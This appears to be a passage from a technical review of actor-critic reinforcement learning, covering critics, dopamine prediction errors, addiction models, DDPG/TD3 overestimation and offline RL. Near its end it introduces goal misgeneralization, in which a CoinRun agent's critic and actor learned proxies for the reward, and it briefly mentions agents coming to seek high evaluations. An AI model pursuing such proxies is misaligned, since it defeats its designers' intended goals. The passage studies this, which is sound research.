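The two-part system greatly improved on BOXES. Hu and Fellman (1994), who built a pole balancer in hardware, describe the system as a refinement of the older program. The improvement is better evidence for the whole system than for the critic, because BOXES also chose its pushes by a different rule. The update rules are better evidence that the critic itself made the difference, because they show how much the actor would have had to learn from each fall without a critic.

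### Samuel's checkers program and Minsky's credit problem

Bootstrapping, or learning from one's own later predictions, was more than twenty years old by 1983. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program scored a position by a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces one side had. At each turn it looked a few moves ahead to score the position more accurately, then changed the weights to bring its score for the previous turn's position closer to the new one.

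But Samuel's update had no reward term, so winning and losing did not affect it directly. Sutton and Barto point out that a program that gave every position the same score would have satisfied the rule perfectly, since no score would ever differ from a later one. Samuel gave the piece-advantage feature a large fixed weight, which made such solutions less likely without ruling them out. During long sessions of play against itself, the program sometimes got worse, and he had to reset its largest adjustable weight to zero before it improved again. Samuel thought this freed it from a local optimum. Sutton and Barto suggest that the scores may instead have become consistent with one another while having little to do with winning.

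In his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky described the problem that such methods address. A game of checkers ends in a win or a loss after dozens of decisions, and a learner has to divide the credit among them. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem. He also connected Samuel's method to secondary reinforcement, another name for the conditioned reinforcement that makes people work for money. A low prediction for box D works the same way on the pole balancer, except that it punishes instead of rewarding.

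Claude Shannon's proposal for a chess program seems to have inspired Samuel, and Sutton and Barto find no sign that he had animal learning in mind. The 1983 system did draw on animal learning. Barto (1995) traces the work to Harry Klopf's idea of generalized reinforcement, which stressed that the order of events matters to how a neuron learns. Barto credits the critic's rule to Sutton, who was developing it for his doctoral thesis at the time. The rule kept Samuel's comparison of successive predictions and added r(t), which tied the predictions to something outside the program.

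### Why the critic suited this task

The designers wanted the pole to stay up and the cart to stay on the track. The program received an external signal of −1 exactly when either condition failed, so it could avoid the penalty only by doing what they wanted.

The critic learned from this signal how close failure was. If the current policy is certain to fail on the next step, the true value is −1, and k steps earlier it is −0.95^k. Twenty steps earlier that is −0.36, and a hundred steps earlier it is −0.006, which is almost the same as 0, the value of never failing. The designers wanted the pole to stay up indefinitely, but the critic's predictions covered little more than the next two seconds. The difference hardly matters for this task as long as the program can still recover when the critic predicts failure, because a program that always avoids falling in the next two seconds never falls.

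Giving each box its own entry also limited the damage from mistakes. When the critic lowered its prediction for D, it changed only the predictions for boxes the program had recently visited. In a neural network that predicts value from shared parameters, correcting the prediction for one state can also change the predictions for others.

The boxes introduced an error of their own. A single box can contain both a pole tilting slowly toward failure and one slowly coming upright, and the critic has to give both the same prediction. A push that lands the pole in the safer part of a dangerous box therefore gets too much blame. Waiting longer wouldn't fix this, because the critic cannot represent the difference. The remedy is to draw the boundaries where they matter for control. Barto and colleagues did some of this by hand, using narrow intervals for angles near vertical and wider ones further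 out.

The program could correct most other errors because it kept learning while it balanced the pole. Starting the critic's values at zero also helped. All true values in this task lie between −1 and 0, so the critic could only overvalue the boxes at first, and corrective feedback tends to fix overvaluation.

Boxes could still become undervalued later. Early in training, the pole may fall repeatedly from a box that a more skilled policy could escape, and the critic's prediction for that box stays low after the policy improves. But the pole is always tipping one way or the other, which carries the program back into boxes it would otherwise avoid. Each time the program recovers from one, the critic's prediction for that box rises.

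## Dopamine and prediction errors in animals

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) applied the mathematics of the 1983 pole balancer to animal brains. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, they compared the TD error with recordings from monkeys and argued that neurons that release dopamine signal roughly the same quantity. Dopamine is a chemical that affects how other neurons respond and how the connections between them change. If the comparison holds, animal brains also reinforce behavior with a difference between predictions, and reward is only one of the inputs.

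Researchers already knew that dopamine was involved in reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways through an electrode, often choosing this over food. Drugs that block dopamine receptors slow rats' learning when they press the bar for food. But these findings didn't show what dopamine neurons signal from one moment to the next.

### Three responses and one formula

The monkeys learned to earn a drop of juice by touching a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead, and the juice no longer produced a burst. On trials where the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its usual rate when the juice would have come.

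The TD error reproduces all of this. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ = 1. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so its prediction just before the light is about 0. After training, the prediction rises to 1 at the light and stays there until the juice is due.

| Event | Reward | New prediction | Old prediction | TD error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
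| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Juice due but missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

The burst at the unexpected juice comes from the reward term r. The burst at the light comes from the new prediction γV_φ(s′), and the dip comes from subtracting the old prediction V_φ(s).

The dip also shows that the monkey predicts when the juice will come. Schultz and colleagues therefore gave the light in their model a separate weight for each time step after it comes on. They concede that nobody knows how the brain keeps track of time in this way. In their simulation, cues come at steps 10 and 20 and the reward at step 60. As the model learns, the error moves from step 60 to step 10, the earliest cue that reliably predicts the reward.

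When the juice came half a second late, the neurons dipped at the usual time and fired when it arrived. When it came half a second early, they fired at once but did not dip at the usual time. A critic that only counted steps since the light would still predict juice at the usual time, giving an error of −1 when none came. Early juice must therefore also cancel the remaining prediction.

The dopamine signal contains little information about the reward. Dopamine neurons respond to a piece of apple in the same way as to juice. They also respond to new stimuli the first few times they appear, and very few respond to cues for unpleasant events. Schultz and colleagues warn that an animal learning from a single number could learn the wrong behavior, such as approaching food when thirsty, unless it can tell which stimulus caused the change in the signal.

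### Supplying the error with a laser

Recordings can't show whether the burst causes learning or just accompanies it. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this with an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a sound predicts sugar water. When a lamp then starts to come on with the sound, the rat learns little about the lamp, even though the same sugar water always follows it. The TD error explains this. Because the sound already predicts the reward, δ is 0 when the reward arrives, and the prediction for the lamp doesn't change. Steinberg and colleagues reasoned that if they made dopamine neurons fire when the reward arrived, the rat should learn about the lamp after all.

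Researchers used genetically modified rats and a virus to make dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, fire in response to laser light from an implanted fiber. For 14 or 15 sessions, the rats heard a 30-second sound and could earn sugar water by going to a port while it played. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound. Each time sugar water arrived on those days, the laser pulsed for one second at 20 pulses per second. A day later, the researchers turned on the lamp alone, with no sugar water or laser, and measured how much more time the rats spent at the port than they had just before the lamp came on.

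One control group got the laser pulses between trials. Another had the same surgery and laser timing as the experimental rats but lacked the gene that made neurons respond to the laser. On the first test trial, the experimental rats spent more time at the port than either control group. The difference between the groups was weaker over all three test trials (p = 0.055), perhaps because the rats were learning that nothing followed the lamp anymore.

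All three groups earned the same sugar water, and the sound predicted it equally well for all. The groups differed in whether dopamine neurons fired when the sugar water arrived, and learning about the lamp varied with that firing.

Steinberg and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which a reward is worse than predicted. When they replaced the sugar water with plain water, control rats soon spent less time at the port. Rats that got laser pulses with the water kept going there more than the controls did, although less than before. The same happened when the researchers gave no liquid at all, and in that experiment the difference remained a day later without the laser.

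The laser doesn't seem to have made the sugar water more rewarding. When the researchers paired it with one of two flavors of sugar water that rats liked equally, the rats didn't come to prefer that flavor. The rats didn't just come to like the port either, because the extra visits came during the cue.

It is less clear what kind of learning the burst caused. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events follow which. They found that the cues did not gain value of their own and that the rats instead linked them to whatever came next, whether or not it was a reward. Steinberg and colleagues' rats may therefore have learned that sugar water follows the lamp, which would also send them to the port. A critic V_φ(s) stores only how good a state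 is, so it can't represent which event follows another.

### Looking for an actor and a critic

In an actor-critic method, the TD error also has to change which actions the learner chooses. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review, describes mice that learned to press a lever that triggered a laser to excite their dopamine neurons. Some kept pressing even when they also received a foot shock. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that animals avoid places where their dopamine neurons are inhibited. It also describes a monkey that got juice after either of two pictures, and dopamine stimulation as well after one of them. The monkey came to prefer that picture within 20 to 25 repetitions.

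Dopamine's effect on learning depends on when the signal comes. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* describes mice that chose left or right after seeing an image. Changing the activity of their dopamine neurons at the outcome affected what they learned, but changing it when the image appeared did not. An actor-critic method would give the same result, because a TD error at the image reinforces whatever came before the image, and the mouse hasn't chosen yet.

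Dopamine neurons send many of their fibers to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. One proposal places the critic in its lower (ventral) part and the actor in its upper (dorsal) part. In *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* (2004), O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues tested this in people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Participants repeatedly chose between two pictures, one of which led to fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30%. In another version, the computer chose and participants only indicated which picture it had picked. A critic is needed to predict the juice in both versions, but an actor has something to learn only in the first, where participants make the choice themselves.

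The researchers calculated the prediction error for each trial and looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it. They found such activity in the ventral striatum in both versions, but in part of the dorsal striatum only when participants made the choices themselves. This fits the proposal, but a correlation in a slow signal can't show that either region does the learning.

Experiments on rats support a different division. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) reports that rats need the ventral striatum to learn a skill, while the dorsal striatum matters for performing it but not for learning it. An actor has to change its own settings as it learns, so a region not needed for learning is a poor match for the actor. The paper calls the ventral striatum a "director" instead of a critic.

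The two regions also develop their dopamine responses at different times. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes a study by Willuhn and colleagues, who measured dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Cues for the drug soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, but did so in the outer part of the dorsal striatum only after extensive training. This later response did not develop if the researchers had damaged the ventral striatum on the same side. The plain actor-critic method sends the same error to the actor and the critic at once, so it wouldn't produce this delay. The evidence that the two regions have different roles is therefore stronger than the evidence that those roles are actor and critic.

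### A drug error that learning cannot cancel

*Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) models addiction by assuming that some drugs keep producing a TD error even after the critic has learned to predict them. Cocaine, for example, raises dopamine levels chemically, whatever the animal predicts. If dopamine carries the TD error, cocaine should produce a positive error every time.

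Leaving out discounting, his formula for entering a state where the animal gets the drug is

δ = max{r + V(s′) − V(s) + D, D}

Here r is the ordinary pleasure of the drug, D is the dopamine it adds chemically, and max means the larger of the two quantities. The second quantity keeps the error from falling below D, however high the critic's prediction rises. If the drug only added D to the ordinary TD error, it would act like a slightly larger reward, and the critic would learn to predict that too.

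Suppose r = 1 and D = 0.025, as in one of Redish's simulations. Suppose also that the critic changes its estimate by a tenth of the error at each visit, and that nothing follows the drug. The table shows the learned value of the state that leads to each outcome.

| Visits | Natural reward of 1 | Natural reward of 1.025 | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
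| 500 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 2.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.412 |

At first, the critic values the drug like any other reward of about that size. From the 37th visit on, the drug's value rises by 0.0025 with each visit. After about 436 visits it passes 2, so the critic assigns the drug a higher value than a natural reward twice as large as the drug's. The drug is no more pleasant than before, since r is still 1, so the whole increase is critic error. Redish's simulated agent has no separate actor. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the value of the state that action leads to, so it takes the drug more and more often.

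The model accounts for the finding that higher prices reduce drug use, but less than they reduce the use of other rewards. In the simulations, drug choices fell with cost at a slope of −0.8, compared with −1.5 for natural rewards. Paying people to stay off drugs should work, and work best early on, before the drug's value has risen far. The model also predicts dopamine release both at the cue and at the drug itself, and Redish cites a rat experiment by Phillips and colleagues that found both.

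Redish also predicted that cocaine should not show blocking, because the drug would still produce an error to learn from even when another cue already predicts it. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (2007) and found that blocking still occurs. This counts against the prediction as Redish stated it, but less against a small D. If the predictions for two cues add up, as they do in Schultz and colleagues' model, a new cue added to a fully trained one gains only 0.0025 per pairing in the example above. After forty pairings its value would be 0.1, compared with about 1 for a cue trained alone, and researchers could easily mistake that for blocking.

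Steinberg and colleagues used a laser to add a burst of dopamine activity when animals received sugar water. The animals' predictions could not cancel this burst, as Redish thought would be true of cocaine's effect, and it overcame blocking. So the mechanism is possible, but cocaine may not trigger it strongly enough. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values rise forever, since the body adapts to the drug. When he reduced the effect of dopamine by 1% after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulations gave similar results. He also noted that dopamine neurons' firing falls much less when a reward is missing than it rises when one is unexpected, and that TD models explain poorly how behavior fades when rewards stop.

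Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv (2008), in *Silencing the Critics*, proposed instead that cocaine impairs the critic. They describe two ways this might happen and say that both fit the existing data. If the critic gave every state the same value, then with γ = 1 the predictions in the TD formula would cancel, leaving δ = r. The actor would learn only from immediate reward, so later harm from an action would not make the actor less likely to repeat it. This differs from Redish's model, in which the critic works normally but learns from a false error. Either could explain why someone keeps choosing a drug, so the choice alone doesn't show which one happened.

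### Learning backward from rewards

A TD learner estimates how much reward tends to follow a cue. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) argue that animals instead look back from a reward for events that usually come before it, and that dopamine reflects these links between cause and outcome rather than a prediction error. They ran eight tests of the TD account and report that the results contradicted it in every test and every animal, while their own model fit all of them.

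Bayes' rule relates the two directions. Suppose a mouse sees twenty flashes and gets ten drops of sugar water, each just after a flash. The backward share, the fraction of rewards that followed a flash, is 1, and the forward share, the fraction of flashes that led to a reward, is 0.5. Multiplying the backward share by the number of rewards and dividing by the number of flashes gives the forward share. An animal that learns backward can therefore make predictions without a critic that updates each prediction from the next one.

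*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* supports the backward account by showing that how much an animal learns from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, the animal learns about ten times as much from each one, so the total training time stays the same. A standard TD learner with a fixed step size should instead learn faster when it gets more rewards in the same time. A TD model that lowers the predicted value during long waits also failed to match the data. A step size that grows with the wait might fix this, but the TD formula doesn't explain why it would grow.

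Qian and colleagues defended the forward account with an experiment in which a cue predicted a reward and the animals also received extra rewards at other times. The animals' response to the cue weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue announced them. TD learning predicts this difference because unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, so the original cue brings a smaller rise in value. It credits announced rewards to the other cue, which leaves the waiting period less valuable. A simple backward learner should treat both kinds of extra reward alike, since neither follows the original cue.

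*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that conclusion premature. It suggests that animals treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. An extra reward announced by a second cue would then still follow something like the original cue, so it would weaken the original cue's link to the reward less than an unannounced one would.

The dispute is still open in 2026. Each side can explain the other's best result by adding an assumption, either a step size that depends on the wait or cues that blend together. The dispute is therefore hard to settle with any single experiment, which is a reason not to treat the eight tests as final.

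Conditioned reinforcement is some of the best evidence that a critic can teach actions. This evidence is older than the dopamine recordings and doesn't depend on how the dispute ends. Schultz and colleagues note that a neutral stimulus that repeatedly comes before a reward starts to work as a reward itself. The laser experiments also show that a burst of dopamine can change later behavior when the reward stays the same.

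These experiments haven't established that the burst at a learned cue reinforces the action that led to the cue. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the neurons at the time of the reward and left open what the cue burst is for. The experiment on mice choosing left or right didn't test this either, because the image came before the choice. The biological evidence is therefore good for the claim that learned predictions can reinforce actions, but weaker for the claim that the brain computes this reinforcement as a TD error.

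## Actors trained to increase the critic's output

In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous control tasks such as moving a robot's joints, reward affects the actor only through the critic. No other common arrangement gives the critic as much control over the policy. By contrast, nobody has settled how far a learned critic directs an animal's actions.

### How DDPG trains its actor

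A robot's joint can take any torque within a range, so a program cannot simply list the possible actions and pick the best. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, point out that even with only three settings per joint, an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. They instead trained an actor network, μ_θ(s), that outputs one action for each state, and improved it with the update

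θ ← θ + α ∇_a Q_φ(s,a) ∇_θ μ_θ(s), where a = μ_θ(s)

The factor ∇_a Q_φ(s,a) is the direction in which changing the action raises the critic's prediction fastest. The factor ∇_θ μ_θ(s) converts this direction into changes to the actor's parameters. Silver and colleagues proved in 2014 that the rule follows the gradient of the actual return if the true action values replace the critic's predictions.

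The critic learns by moving Q_φ(s,a) toward the target

y = r + γQ_φ′(s′, μ_θ′(s′))

The reward r appears only here in the algorithm. The primes mark *target networks*, copies of the actor and critic that move a small fraction of the way toward the originals at each update. With a fraction of 0.005, a copy needs about 138 updates to move halfway to the original.

DDPG trains on samples from a replay buffer, a large store of past steps that mostly came from earlier versions of the actor. This is off-policy learning, because the critic estimates the value of the current policy from data generated by other policies.

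Suppose the delivery robot now chooses a speed a, and its true return is 1 − (a − 1)², which is highest at a = 1. At a speed of 0.9, the true slope is +0.2, so the actor should speed up. If the critic's error is 0.01 × sin(100a), with the angle in radians, its predictions are never off by more than 0.01. Yet the critic's slope at 0.9 is 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25, so the actor slows down. As in the bias formula for one-step updates, only errors that vary with the action affect the actor's update, but here the effect depends on how steeply they vary.

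DDPG worked well despite this risk. Lillicrap and colleagues trained it on more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same settings. On simple tasks, the critic's predictions matched the returns in test runs without systematic error. On harder tasks the predictions were worse, but the actor still learned good policies. In a car-racing game, the actor learned to drive a full lap in some runs but learned nothing sensible in others.

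The actor can run without the critic after training, which matters in the debate over whether agents trained this way come to seek high evaluations.

### How soft actor-critic differs

DDPG's actor outputs a single action, so it can settle on one narrow peak in the critic's predictions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trains an actor that outputs a probability for each action. The algorithm adjusts the actor to raise the average of

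Q_φ(s,a) − T log π(a|s)

The second term is a bonus for randomness, and the temperature T sets its size. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) notes that setting T to zero recovers the ordinary goal of maximizing return.

With the bonus, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q_φ/T). Suppose two actions are equally good, but the critic overestimates one by 0.1. An actor that always takes the highest-rated action would choose the overrated one every time. SAC would choose it 73% of the time at T = 0.1, and about 52% of the time at T = 1. The randomness limits how strongly the policy responds to a small error, and it keeps the agent trying other actions. Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC's results are very similar across random seeds, unlike those of other off-policy methods. But a large enough critic error will still outweigh the bonus.

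### Why the critic tends to overestimate

A critic's errors come from limited data and from using one network for all states and actions. Bootstrapping then passes these errors on to earlier states.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows how small errors add up. If training leaves a TD error at each step, the critic's prediction equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of those TD errors. With γ = 0.99, a critic whose prediction is 0.01 above its target at every step will overestimate the return of a long run by 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.

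The critic's errors also stop averaging out once the algorithm favors the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but at least one is +1 in three cases out of four, so the higher of the two averages 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages +0.998.

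Now suppose an earlier state also has two actions, both leading to this choice, and its estimates have the same kind of noise. With γ = 1 and no rewards, every true value is 0, but the higher estimate averages +1 in this earlier state and +1.5 one step before it.

DDPG never computes a maximum over actions, but moving the actor up the critic's gradient can cause overestimation, as taking a maximum does. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this by comparing two small updates to the same actor, one along the critic's gradient and one along the true gradient. For example, suppose the critic predicts a return of 11 for the actor updated along the critic's gradient and 10 for the other, while their actual returns are 9 and 10. The critic is correct about the second actor but overestimates the first by 2. The proof requires small steps and a critic that does not, on average, underestimate the actor updated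 along the true gradient.

The overestimate can then lead to further overestimates. When the critic gives a poor action a high value, the actor takes that action more often, and the critic uses the same high value in its targets for earlier states.

### When the predictions grow without limit

Overestimates can stay moderate, but they can also grow without limit when a learner combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, as DDPG does. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

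In a standard example, the critic has one adjustable number, w, and predicts w for state A and 2w for state B. A always leads to B, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. Suppose w starts at 1, γ = 0.99, the step size is 0.1, and the data contain only the transition from A to B. The TD error is 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w, so each update multiplies w by 1.098. Raising the prediction for A also raises the prediction for B, which raises the target for A again. After 50 updates, w is about 107.

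Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth:

- If the critic trains on actual returns instead of bootstrapping, the target for A is 0 and w shrinks.
- If A and B have separate entries, B stays at its initial value of 2 and A settles at 1.98. Both are wrong, but neither grows.
- If the data also include what happens after B, where the episode ends with no reward, each pair of updates multiplies w by about 0.66.

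The triad makes divergence possible but not inevitable. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) analyzes when an update brings all the predictions closer to the correct ones. This is more likely when correcting one prediction changes others only a little, when the step size is small and when the data cover every action often enough. The paper's condition guarantees stability but is extremely restrictive, so a network that violates it may still learn well. The greatest risk of divergence comes from a network that generalizes strongly to actions missing from the data. A slight rise in the predicted values of these actions raises the targets for other actions, and the network then generalizes from those higher values back to the missing actions.

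Target networks slow this loop by keeping the targets nearly still while the critic learns. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG needed slowly updated copies of both the actor and the critic to train consistently without diverging. Fujimoto and colleagues later investigated why, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the policy fixed, the critic's values settled at similar levels whether the target networks updated slowly or copied the critic at every step. When the actor was also learning to choose actions with high predicted values, fast-updating target networks made the critic's values diverge. Bootstrapping alone was therefore not enough to cause divergence in this test.

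### What TD3 changed

To measure overestimation, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. At intervals, they averaged the critic's predictions over 10,000 states and compared the result with a Monte Carlo estimate of the true value. This estimate was the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy from states in the replay buffer. They plot both averages as curves and describe the overestimation as very clear, but do not report its size as a number.

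Their remedy, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), makes three changes to DDPG. The main one is to train two critics and use the lower of their predictions in the target. In the example with two worthless actions, suppose a second critic makes independent errors of the same size. The actor picks the action that the original critic rates higher.

| Prediction used in the target | Average error |
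|---|---|
| The original critic's | +0.5 |
| The second critic's | 0 |
| The lower of the two | −0.25 |

The two critics' errors are not independent, because both critics train on the same replay buffer and on targets that involve each other. Fujimoto and colleagues found that using only the second critic's prediction reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. Taking the minimum of the two predictions reduced it further but can cause underestimation. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that several later experiments confirmed this underestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so errors in the values of those actions spread less, though they also last longer.

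TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so the critic can reduce its errors before they affect the actor. Finally, it uses target smoothing, which adds random noise to the next action when computing the target so that similar actions get similar values. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is cut off at ±0.5. In the speed example, noise of this size would average out almost all of the ripple in the target.

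The table shows the results of removing one change at a time. Each score is the average return over the last ten evaluations in ten runs of a million steps. HalfCheetah and Ant are simulated running robots.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without paired critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
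| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| DDPG with TD3's network and settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| DDPG, standard code | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |

The paired critics mattered most. Removing them lowered the score by about 80% on Ant and 44% on Hopper and Walker2d, but made little difference on HalfCheetah, where most of the gain over standard DDPG came from the new network and settings.

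The highest HalfCheetah score, 10,307, came from a variant that overestimated about as much as DDPG in the researchers' measurements. This is consistent with the size of a critic's average error being a poor guide to how much harm it does. But the experiment didn't measure how the errors varied between actions, so it can't show why the variant scored well on HalfCheetah despite them.

A newer version of SAC also uses paired critics. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the version in their comparison lacked them, and that the newer one was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

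### Learning from a fixed dataset

Corrective feedback depends on the agent trying the actions it overrates. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset, as in offline or batch reinforcement learning, cannot try them.

Suppose the delivery robot has records of trips at speeds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with returns of 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96. A critic that fits a straight line to these points is within 0.03 of each one. At a speed of 2, it predicts a return of 1.93, while the true return is 0. The actor follows the upward slope and keeps increasing the speed. One real trip at a speed of 2 would expose the error, but the dataset contains none. Bootstrapping can also carry this error into the targets for earlier states, including states that the data cover well.

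Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error and tested it on Hopper with DDPG. They trained a new agent on three kinds of data:

- everything that another DDPG agent had collected over a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions so that the data were varied
- the data that another agent was collecting as it learned, with both agents training on the same data
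- a million steps from a DDPG agent that had finished training and acted as the expert

In all three cases, the new agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The result with shared data is the most informative, because the two agents used the same algorithm and dataset, but only one of them chose the actions. That agent did better in every trial, and its value estimates stayed stable while the other agent's diverged. With expert data, the new agent soon learned actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates grew far above the Monte Carlo returns.

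Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) reduces extrapolation error by keeping the agent close to actions in the dataset. It trains a separate network to generate actions like those in the data for a given state. The agent draws several candidates from this network, adjusts each within a small range and takes the one the critic rates highest. BCQ imitates the data when it uses one candidate and no adjustment, but with many candidates and a wide range it becomes ordinary Q-learning and the extrapolation error returns.

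BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task, though plain imitation did better when the data came from an expert. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had collected all the data, neither standard algorithms nor the existing batch algorithms outperformed that policy.

### A penalty for actions the data don't support

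*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which changes the critic instead of restricting the actor. CQL adds a penalty to the critic's training loss that lowers predictions for actions the learned policy favors and raises them for actions in the dataset. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the usual training targets keep the predictions for observed actions stable, so the penalty mostly lowers those for unseen actions.

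If the critic has a separate entry for every action, minimizing the basic form of this loss gives

Q(s,a) = y(s,a) − c [π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1]

Here y is the usual bootstrapped target, c is the weight of the penalty, π is the policy being trained and β is how often the action appears in the data for that state. Suppose c = 0.1, the data contain one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the policy chooses each half the time. The common action's value rises by 0.04 and the rare one's falls by 0.4, so the policy's average predicted value falls by about 0.18.

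Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, this average is no higher than the policy's true value. The critic can still overrate individual actions, as it would the common action here if that action's target were accurate. The proof for the full algorithm also requires the policy to change slowly, so they set the actor's learning rate to between a tenth and a third of the critic's.

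Kumar and colleagues show that conservative Q-learning (CQL) widens the gap between the critic's values for actions in the data and its values for actions the policy would otherwise favor. With CQL, the critic's errors push the policy toward actions in the data.

They compared CQL with SAC and with plain imitation on standard datasets. The scores are normalized returns averaged over four seeds.

| Dataset | Imitation | SAC | CQL |
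|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 2.1 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| HalfCheetah, expert policy | 107.0 | −1.9 | 104.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 1.3 | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 0.7 | 0.8 | 91.1 |

SAC learned less from the HalfCheetah expert's data than from a random policy's data. Extrapolation error would explain this, because an expert tries few bad actions, so its data contain little evidence of what those actions lead to. CQL did about as well as imitation on the expert data and far better on the mixed data, where imitation copies bad actions as well as good ones.

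Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted values with actual returns on three tasks. CQL's predictions were below the actual returns on all three, while the other methods tended to overestimate. Those methods included taking the minimum over several critics, which is TD3's main remedy for overestimation, so that remedy was not reliable when the agent could not collect new data. Several critics trained on the same dataset can all be wrong about an action it doesn't contain.

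A drawback of CQL's conservatism is that it depends on how the data were collected and not only on which actions are good. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data in varying proportions for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data grew. If most of the data for a state come from a random policy, the penalty can favor that policy's common actions over the expert's rare ones.

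### Current practice and language models

Some recent work still uses the early methods for controlling critic errors. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on TD3 and keeps its paired critics and target smoothing. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) changes how DDPG samples from its replay buffer but keeps the slowly moving target networks. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater vehicle to follow pipelines, includes DDPG with a single critic and target networks, essentially the 2015 design. These examples don't establish how common each method is.

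In their June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues found no work that trains a language model to increase a critic's output in this way. The actor-critic methods they found for language models all use the critic to reduce noise in the policy update, as PPO does.

Part of the difficulty is that a token can't be adjusted slightly, so DDPG's gradient with respect to the action has no direct equivalent. Versions of SAC exist for discrete actions, but Yang and colleagues note that these assume a small number of actions, while a language model chooses among roughly 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. Calculating gradients through a large critic also takes a great deal of compute. Yang and colleagues suggest that smaller critics could make the approach practical, so the gap they found in June 2026 may not last.

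A critic can influence a language model's choice of tokens more directly than by training the model. Yang and colleagues describe a method called ILQL, which trains a critic on a fixed dataset with conservative targets and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. As the model writes, the critic's values raise or lower the probability of each possible next token, so a token the critic overrates immediately becomes more likely.

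## What the critic learned in CoinRun

The experiments on simulated robots compared critics' predictions with actual returns. A critic can do well on that comparison and still base its predictions on the wrong feature, if that feature always accompanies reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes a critic like this in an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent's actor had also learned a proxy for the reward, but a different one from the critic's.

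### The game and the moved coin

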